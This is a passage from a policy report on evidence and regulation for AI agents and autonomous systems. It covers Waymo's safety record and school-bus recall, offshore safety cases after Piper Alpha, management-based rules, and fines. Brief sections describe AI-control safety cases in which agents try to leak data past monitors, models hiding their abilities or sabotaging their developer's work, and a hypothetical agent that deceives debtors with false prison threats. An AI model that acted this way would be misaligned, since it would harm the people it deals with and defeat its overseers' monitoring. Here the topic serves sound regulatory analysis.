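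Who decides what counts as proof matters as much as the choice of measure. Black explains that under broad principles, what counts depends on who has the final say, whether a court, a regulator or an ombudsman, and she describes a "battle for interpretive control". Consultants and advisers often join firms and regulators in discussing what a principle means, but consumers rarely do. Firms can therefore cite customers' survey answers as evidence of fairness without giving those customers a say in whether the answers prove it.

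### What companies must report

The most developed reporting duty for autonomous systems covers self-driving cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact. On 23 January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

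Reporting duties on AI developers are newer and apply to more serious events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An unsuitable travel policy would fall far below either threshold. The AI Act also has an incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it depends on the rules the EU has postponed.

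British financial firms have a broader duty. Principle 11 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses requires them to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told. That could well include a pattern of bad sales by an agent, but a firm can report the pattern only after noticing it.

Voluntary disclosure does little to fill these gaps. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, which matter because an agent has tools and permissions that its underlying model lacks. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries before publication. According to the AI Agent Index website, 23% responded, with substantive comments on only four agents.

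These figures cover only what developers have published, and some may have run tests without publishing the results. A regulator with the right powers could demand those results. A broker choosing between two agents usually can't, so it would have to test the agents itself.

### How many clean runs support a low failure rate

Suppose the broker reviews every sale thoroughly and finds no failures. Whether this record supports a rate below 1 in 10,000 depends on the number of sales. If each sale fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* sales are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

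(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To show that the failure rate is under 1 in 10,000, the broker therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. If a reviewer takes half an hour to check whether a policy suited its buyer, checking all 30,000 runs takes 15,000 hours, or eight to nine years for one person. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the broker needs 60,000 clean runs, because the observed failure rate is half the true rate.

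This test can fail good agents as well as bad ones. An agent that averages one failure in 10,000 sales has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, which is the accepted risk of a false pass. But an agent that averages one failure in 30,000 sales, three times better than required, still has only a 37% chance of doing so. If one failure occurs, the broker needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same limit.

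#### Related runs

Testers can generate many runs with little effort by writing a few hundred scenarios and varying the details. For example, a tester could write 300 customer stories and produce 100 versions of each, with different names, destinations and wording. That makes 30,000 runs, but they aren't independent. If the agent fails to ask about a heart condition in one version of a story, it will probably fail to ask in many of the other 99.

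A standard correction from survey sampling estimates how many independent runs the set is worth. With *m* variants of each scenario and a correlation *r* between the results of variants of the same scenario, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 30,000 runs are then worth about 2,750 independent ones, which support a failure rate of only about 1 in 900. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

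| Correlation between variants | Independent runs that 30,000 are worth | Failure rate a clean record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 590 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Adding more variants of each scenario soon helps very little. With 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same scenario, even a million variants of each would give no more information than 3,000 independent runs. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 100 variants per scenario, the tester would need about 3,270 scenarios.

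The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because without any failures there is no way to see whether failures cluster. The tester has to assume a value, perhaps based on failures of an earlier version or on less serious mistakes in the same tests. A developer that assumes 0.01 and a regulator that assumes 0.5 would draw very different conclusions from the same perfect result. The standard should therefore specify the value, or at least require the developer to justify its choice.

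Runs from real use are not necessarily independent either. For example, thousands of customers may ask almost the same question after an airline collapses. But real use does include situations the tester didn't think of.

#### Updates

As with the refund agent, a new model or task can invalidate the count. At 200 sales a day, the broker needs five months to reach 30,000 sales, so it could easily have to start again before finishing its first count. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, and warned that outcomes are harder to test where models change quickly.

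Restarting after every small change would be excessive, since some changes, such as correcting the colour of a button, can't plausibly affect suitability. But a change can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it, so the broker should have to explain why the earlier runs still count. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so many operators may have to give this explanation after a single developer's update.

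### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured autonomous systems in public use. Their crashes are visible, companies have to report them, and police records allow a comparison with human drivers. The most thorough recent comparison by outsiders is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written by researchers who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

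The study covers Waymo's driverless operation in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The human figures come from the same urban areas and exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

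The two sets of crashes were not directly comparable, because people leave about half of their crashes unreported, while the companies had to report even trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues cut 1,692 records from all the companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or took place under manual driving. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. This judgement is subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion.

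The overall figure combines cities with very different results. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human crash rate, that distance would result in about two crashes, so a single crash could reverse the result.

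Waymo publishes its own, more recent comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo bases the human benchmark on police records and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses the crash reports it files with NHTSA and lists them so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

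Waymo's figures also show that a clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. The company reports no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the same rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 67.1, or about 0.045 per million miles, below the human benchmark of 0.15. Waymo also reports none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the record doesn't show that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Atlanta on this measure.

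Driverless cars appear safer partly because they often carry nobody who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of reported driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Driverless crashes injured someone less often than human-driven crashes, and empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Teoh and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing all crashes that people would report.

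Towing is another misleading proxy for crash severity, because fleet operators tow driverless cars that can't resume driving, however slight the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Treating any tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

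Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the industry. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but no national rule requires other companies to publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues consider reading every crash narrative unsustainable as fleets grow. A regulator of financial agents would be in a worse position unless it required operators to report the number of transactions as well as failures.

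### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on while it was still signalling. Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. The software in some cars then wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and drove it past the bus to get out of the way.

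Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, but those miles could not reveal a fault that first appeared with the August software release. Crash statistics would not have revealed it afterwards either, because it caused no collisions. Regulators found the problem before it injured a child because they could check for a property such as "stays stopped for a signalling school bus".

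Outsiders could also easily see the breach. Some buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, and the law leaves little room for argument about whether passing was illegal. Waymo identified its first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. But NHTSA's file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), records that media reports prompted the investigation the agency opened on 17 October. The Austin school district later documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA then asked Waymo whether it had complied, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

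Waymo had already updated the software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all from before the update was complete. So far the outcome-based rule seemed to have worked. Outsiders saw the breach, the regulator asked about it, and the company chose its own remedy and applied it to the whole fleet within weeks.

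But the violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The original software fault doesn't seem to have caused this violation, but a standard for the deployed system has to include the people who advise the car.

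In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA kept the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

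The fix did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards lasted up to a year. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly rate dropped sharply. Citations also miss some violations, since Waymo's first known violation didn't lead to one. To find out how well the fix worked, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the update, and how often they drove past it.

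## What to require when harm is too rare to measure

School-bus violations are at least frequent enough to count, but some harms are so rare that a regulator has nothing to count until a disaster happens. Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to pay household bills from the accounts of 20,000 customers. Occasional payments to the wrong company are easy to count and refund, but the regulator most wants to prevent the agent from sending £10 million of customers' money to criminals in a single night.

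A year without such a disaster is almost no evidence that the agent is safe. The rule of three applies to years as well as runs. After *T* years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T* a year, so one clean year is compatible with three disasters a year. Even a long record is weak evidence. No accident on a British offshore platform has been as deadly as the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, but if the risk has stayed constant, the 38 clean years since then are still compatible with one such disaster every 13 years.

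According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the Health and Safety Executive warned in 2018 that operators had come "perilously close to disaster". Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated Piper Alpha, said in a speech the same year that warning signs often precede major accidents. Regulators can count these signs, such as gas leaks on a platform or payments that a bank blocks. However, the counts cover only the causes of disaster that somebody has already thought of. A count of gas leaks, for example, doesn't measure the risk that a ship will hit the platform.

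Safety regulators therefore look at the firm's reasoning and management as well as its record. They can require the firm to argue that its system is safe before it operates, or they can require the firm to manage its risks without first convincing them that the system is safe.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, a light, flammable liquid called condensate leaked and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and caused further explosions. The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 men survived. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that the public inquiry found workers had been maintaining a pump and its safety valve at the same time.

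Lord Cullen's inquiry found that management failures led to the leak. Drilling Contractor's *Piper Alpha 25 years on* lists some of them. The platform had no procedure for handing over between shifts, training was poor, and workers often ignored the permit system that should have stopped one team from starting equipment that another was repairing.

Detailed rules had not prevented any of this. The Robens reforms had changed safety law on land, but the Department of Energy still regulated offshore platforms prescriptively. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) describes a "compliance mentality" in which oil companies had little reason to assess the risks of their own platforms. Cullen's report, published in November 1990, sharply criticised Occidental and the department's inspectors (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). It made 106 recommendations, and the government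 immediately accepted them all, according to Barrell (1992).

Two of them changed the whole system. HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, and every installation had to have a safety case. The energy secretary told the Commons that operators would audit their own safety management and the regulator would review the audits (Hansard, 1990). The regulations took effect in May 1993. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

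### From hazard to acceptance

A safety case for a platform takes six steps, which a gas fire can illustrate.

1. **Hazards.** The operator lists the events that could kill many people, such as a gas fire, a collision with a ship or the failure of the moorings.
2. **Claims.** For each hazard, the operator states what has to be true for people to be safe. One claim might be that everyone can reach a lifeboat if gas ignites near the compressors.
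3. **Argument.** The operator breaks the claim into smaller ones that together support it. Detectors notice the gas, valves cut off the supply, the walls hold back the fire for an hour, and evacuation takes 40 minutes.
4. **Evidence.** Fire tests, maintenance records and drills support the smaller claims. Operators also use quantitative risk assessment, which combines the estimated frequency of each accident with its likely consequences to give an expected number of deaths a year.
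5. **Independent verification.** A competent person who is not responsible for the safety-critical equipment, such as the valves and detectors, checks it throughout the platform's life.
6. **Acceptance.** HSE's specialists look for weaknesses and raise them in writing. The operator has to satisfy them before it can operate, and must later revise the case when the platform or the state of knowledge changes.

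The operator must also show that it has reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This test comes from workplace law and sets no fixed level of acceptable risk. It requires each further safety measure unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. An operator that has halved the risk of fire must still consider whether to build another fire wall. It must also consider timing, since it may be reasonably practicable to make a cheap improvement this year rather than next.

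HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) shows that HSE's assessors changed what companies did. By March 1995 they had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year after HSE questioned its ALARP reasoning. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. It had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrading the rig.

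### Whether offshore risk fell

We can't test the change by comparing leaks of oil and gas, which the industry calls hydrocarbon releases, before and after it, because no comparable earlier figures exist. Bruce explains in *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database* that information on leaks was scarce until Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database. HSE's published statistics start in October 1992, when companies had already spent four years reacting to the disaster and the regulations were only seven months from taking effect.

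The "after" figures show a large fall. HSE grades releases as minor, significant or major by their potential to cause a fire or explosion, and the table combines significant and major releases. The figures come from WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003), Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*, HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) and, for the latest year, *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) from OEUK, the industry's trade body.

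| Period | Major and significant releases |
|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 152 |
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2008/09 | 61 |
| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2012 | 47 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 19 |

The reporting rules changed in the mid-2010s, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The grading also involves judgement. HSE (2025) told an industry committee that 2024 seemed to have had no major releases, but that some significant gas releases had been downgraded because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate.

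Minor releases are even harder to interpret. They rose from 66 in 1997/98 to 128 in 2001/02, but HSE suspected the rise was due to better reporting by companies. Comparisons between years also need to account for how much oil and gas was produced and for changes in reporting rules. In both 2012 and 2021 there were 67 reported releases for every million barrels a day of production, but 28 of the 91 releases in 2021 were reportable only under newer EU rules. Without them, the 2021 rate would be about 46.

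Even a real fall could have other causes. HSE and the industry ran a joint campaign to halve serious leaks by 2004, and this may have reduced leaks more than any safety case did. Other conditions made leaks more likely. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* mentions ageing equipment and cost-cutting at a time when serious leaks were increasing again.

Acheampong and colleagues tried to allow for some of these factors. After adjusting for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth, they found that releases fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011. They attribute the fall to operators' and the regulator's commitment to the principles behind the safety case. But the trend was no longer statistically significant once they added the oil price to the model. Their data also start in the year the regime came fully into force, and the regime covered every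 installation in British waters, so they had no unregulated platforms for comparison.

HSE's own early estimate has similar problems. HSE took 13 installations whose safety cases gave usable figures and calculated that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Operators' staff and contractors had produced those figures. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and commercial plans were part of the reason for the work on them. When researchers interviewed 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten said Cullen's report had been the main influence.

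Safety cases probably made platforms safer, since assessors' questions led to new mooring lines and better fire protection. But nobody can say how much of the fall in leaks was due to safety cases.

### Nimrod, and the search for confirmation

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. A safety case is supposed to make up for the weakness of a clean record as evidence, but the people involved had treated this one as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

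Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, so engineers should start by trying to show that it is unsafe. She also found little hard evidence that safety cases work, and the offshore figures add little to it.

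Defenders can reply that the Nimrod case lacked a truly independent reader. The Ministry of Defence both owned the aircraft and regulated its safety, whereas HSE has no interest in keeping a platform open. HSE's 1995 evaluation suggested that knowing a regulator will probe their case makes operators prepare more thoroughly, and that this may matter as much as the changes HSE's assessors demand. Haddon-Cave also wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the system do more of the work. A regulator can also answer Leveson's objection by requiring the firm to list, next to each claim, the ways it could be false.

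These replies depend on somebody reading the document closely, which gets harder as it grows. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) found that offshore safety cases kept getting longer and less usable. HSE carried out the review itself and still judged the regime "fit for purpose". It relied mainly on the opinions of operators, safety representatives and regulators, who may well be right but have a stake in the outcome. Even in HSE's early survey, almost a quarter of offshore workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

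### A safety case for an agent that pays bills

The payments company could write a short safety case for its agent. The main claim is that the agent can't send more than £50,000 of customers' money to criminals before a person stops it. Four smaller claims support the main one, each with a reason it might be false.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lets the agent pay approved billers, and caps all its other payments at £50,000 a day in total | The bank refused test payments above the cap | Criminals get a fake energy company onto the approved list |
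| The agent can't change the list or the cap, or move money any other way | A full list of its permissions, and a hired team of attackers who found no way round them | A more capable model or a more patient attacker finds one |
| Staff notice wrong payments within a day | Staff noticed all 50 wrong payments in a staged test | Real frauds look more like ordinary bills |
| A stop order halts the agent and its queued payments | Monthly timed drills | A helper agent keeps running |

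The second claim is the weakest. The bank enforces the cap whatever the agent decides, so a test of the cap is strong evidence that it works. But nobody can test every other route to the money. The agent might find a password in an old email, or persuade an employee to approve a new "energy supplier". The attackers' failure shows only that they didn't find a route in the time they had. The staged test is also weaker than it looks, because staff could miss about 6% of wrong payments and still catch all 50 in the test.

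*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data in a mock-up of the real setting, while the company uses its monitoring to try to stop them. The safety case then needs three further claims: that the testers got the model to attempt leaks about as skilfully as it could, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the mock-up, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the tests to the real risk. This approach is useful because it doesn't assume that the agent has good intentions, but the first claim is hard to establish if a model can hide its abilities.

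In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and argue that the agent itself is honest. They would train it by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Their argument holds only if doing well in these debates makes a system mostly honest and the system stays that way in use. They present both as open research problems, so a regulator could not yet accept such an argument for an agent with access to bank accounts.

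Anthropic has come closer to a real safety case. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or otherwise act against its intentions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but not with every argument. This review was a much more serious check than Nimrod had. But Anthropic could choose its own reviewer, and no regulator had the power to reject the report.

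The ALARP test would be difficult to apply to the bill-paying agent. Suppose having a person approve every payment to a new payee would cost £300,000 a year and prevent the £10 million loss altogether. If that loss has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £200,000 a year. The precaution costs one and a half times as much, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the company must take it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is only £10,000 a year. The precaution then costs 30 times as much, so the company can probably leave it out. Because no available data could settle which probability is right, a regulator that adopted this test for agents should put the burden of proof on the company, as the 1974 Act does.

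### Rules about managing risk

A full safety case is expensive. Offshore companies had spent about £1.2–1.4 billion on theirs by the end of 1995, including the resulting work on their installations. A management-based rule can require less, because the firm doesn't necessarily need approval before it starts.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain when such rules make sense. If firms are alike, the regulator can find one good method and prescribe it. If results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a target and let firms choose their methods. Management-based rules are most useful when firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure. Food factories meet both conditions, since they handle very different products and an inspector can't test every sandwich for bacteria. AI agents that could cause rare disasters also meet both. A bill-paying agent's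 ordinary errors don't meet the second condition, because its operator can count them.

The best-known evidence that these rules work comes from American factories. Fourteen states had passed laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce toxic pollution, but most did not require them to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare how releases changed in states with and without these laws. This comparison controls for fixed differences between plants and for nationwide trends. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the effect lasted only about six years.

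That is stronger evidence than any of the offshore figures because it includes a comparison group, but it still has weaknesses. States that passed planning laws may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear found that these thresholds could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall there. The loss of effect after six years may mean that plants made the cheap improvements first and then planned out of habit.

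Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that management-based rules should be the main way of regulating AI. Firms would have to document what their system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it and keep watching it in use, and auditors would check their work. Coglianese and Crum call this approach a "leash" because it gives the technology room to move but requires a person to keep hold of it. They think "guardrails", meaning fixed rules about either design or results, suit AI badly because it has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to specify what every system must do.

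Coglianese and Crum give the example of the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night, as they suggest, but a reviewer who didn't think of night driving would have approved the plan.

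Coglianese and Crum's argument is convincing for general-purpose models, which no single performance test could cover, but less so for an agent with one job. They accept this, and say that an AI braking system should still have to pass the usual test for brakes. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays bills can have both a risk plan and a measurable limit on wrong payments. The evidence they cite that management-based rules work comes from pollution control and food safety, so these rules remain untested for AI agents.

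### The paperwork objection

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on duties of this kind. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout the system's life. It must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, look for new ones once the system is on the market, and adopt measures against them. Other articles require technical documentation, logs, human oversight and a quality management system.

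To meet these duties, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says providers should start with a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. It also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. On that reading, these process duties would keep some agents off the market altogether. But by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow were still drafts.

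The Act also classifies agents by their use rather than by how much damage they could do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also does something on the high-risk list, such as assessing creditworthiness. The bill-paying agent could therefore empty 20,000 accounts without ever being subject to Article 9.

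California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it secures the model against theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that evade human control while the developer is using them internally.

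Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, which is an improvement on voluntary promises. But the developer also decides how much to promise. The state can enforce a promise to stop work if a model passes a named test, but a company can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". The law doesn't require an independent audit or the state's approval of the framework. It does require developers to publish and justify significant changes, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

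Critics object that laws like these verify paperwork, and a risk register doesn't by itself make an agent safer. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that some firms will "go through the motions" and would rely on audits to prevent it. An audit works only if the auditor looks beyond the documents, for example by asking what the firm has changed because of its risk analysis. An offshore operator could point to its new mooring lines. If the payments company can't name a permission it removed or a launch it delayed, its plan has probably had no effect.

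### When a fixed limit is better

Even offshore, the first new law after Piper Alpha was prescriptive. In 1989, more than a year before Cullen reported, the Department of Energy required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Ruptured pipelines had made the fire far worse, and a valve could shut off a ruptured pipeline. An inspector could also see whether a platform had one, so there was little reason to wait for every operator to reach the same conclusion in its own safety case.

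A fixed prohibition or limit works better than a safety case or a risk plan when the regulator can name the dangerous act in advance, an inspector can easily recognise it, and the drawbacks of banning it are small compared with the harm. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments. Coglianese and Crum would accept a rule requiring chatbots to give crisis line details to users who ask how to harm themselves.

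One prohibition that meets these conditions is that agents handling other people's money should not be able to raise their own spending limits or approve their own new payees. Almost no legitimate task requires these powers, and the bank can enforce the rule without knowing how the agent works. A breach would be obvious from the bank's records, but the second claim in the safety case would still need evidence that the agent has no other way to get at the money.

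A cap on payments is harder to set. A limit of £50,000 a day would block a customer's house purchase, so the company would need a person to handle exceptions, and criminals would then try to deceive that person. Fixed rules also fail when the same harm can happen in a way they don't cover. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input to an AI model. The model can still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may prevent its developer from checking whether it does.

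## Proving a breach and making penalties count

Even a breach that is obvious from a bank's records has no consequences until somebody acts on it. A regulator has to detect the breach, attribute it to someone, prove it, punish it and get it corrected. Suppose a debt collection company uses an AI agent to phone debtors, and a rule prohibits misleading them. The agent finds that people pay sooner if it tells them they could go to prison, which is false for ordinary consumer debts in Britain.

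People frightened by the agent's threats may pay rather than complain, so the regulator may never hear about the threats. If it does, the company may blame the integrator that set up the agent, and the integrator may blame the developer's model. Recordings would prove what the agent said, if the company kept them. The fine has to be large enough to deter the company, and the company has to change the agent and repay the people it misled.

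An agent that repeats a breach is easier to catch than an employee who lapses once. If each false threat has a 1% chance of leading to a complaint, 1,000 threats are almost certain to lead to at least one complaint. But a regulator that receives one complaint will see only one false threat unless it asks about the other 999.

### Liability afterwards or regulation beforehand

The state could let victims sue over this kind of harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough or the state should regulate before harm occurs.

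First, liability works well when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because the firm can then choose the right precautions itself. The debt collector knows its customers better than any regulator does, but it may know little about how the model behaves when told to maximise payments. A regulator that hears from fifty collectors could notice a fault before any one of them does.

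Shavell's second condition concerns whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm that couldn't has too little reason to prevent the harm. Agents make this problem worse. With them, a company with ten employees can phone a million people, but it still has only the assets of a ten-person company.

Firms also take too little care when they are likely to escape a lawsuit because each loss is small, the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it. All three can apply to harm caused by an AI agent. Someone who paid a £40 late fee out of fear won't hire a lawyer, and may not know that the caller was an AI.

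The last condition is administrative cost, which favours liability. Courts spend money only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to inspect harmless firms too. Approving every shop's refund agent in advance would be wasteful, because most of these agents will never do much damage.

Liability is therefore adequate for an agent whose victims notice the mistake, know whom to sue and face an operator that can pay. A refund agent that wrongly refuses a customer £200 comes fairly close. The debt collection agent doesn't, and neither does a bill-paying agent that could lose £10 million in a night. Shavell thought society should often use liability and regulation together, since each has gaps. An outcome-based rule backed by fines fills some of the gaps in liability, because the regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. If the rule names a property, the regulator can act before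 there is a victim. But a fine, like a court award, deters only a firm that expects to be caught and can pay.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the false threats cause £10 million of harm, and the regulator detects one such case in five. A £10 million fine would then cost the company only £2 million on average. For the average penalty to equal the harm, the fine has to be

£10 million / 0.2 = £50 million

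If the company is worth £20 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × £20 million, or £4 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend £5 million on a better agent, even if that agent prevented all £10 million of harm.

Raising the maximum fine would have no effect on this company, but detecting half of the cases would, because the expected penalty (0.5 × £20 million) would then equal the harm. The regulator could also require the company to buy insurance before it uses an agent, or penalise the managers, who still have something to lose if the company goes bankrupt.

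Regulators calculate real fines differently. The FSA announced in March 2010 that it would base a firm's fine on up to 20% of its revenue from the product or business area linked to the breach, as Black explains. If the debt collector had earned £30 million from the calls, the basis for its fine would be at most £6 million, or £1.2 million after multiplying by the one in five chance of detection. A firm can usually afford a fine based on revenue, but it may be far too small when an agent does a lot of damage while earning little.

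### Whether firms had fair warning

A large fine is hard to justify if the firm couldn't have known what the rule required. Black describes the fear that broad duties let regulators "put the boot in retrospectively". When the FSA was new, its chair and chief executive assured firms that it would not take action against them for breaching a principle alone.

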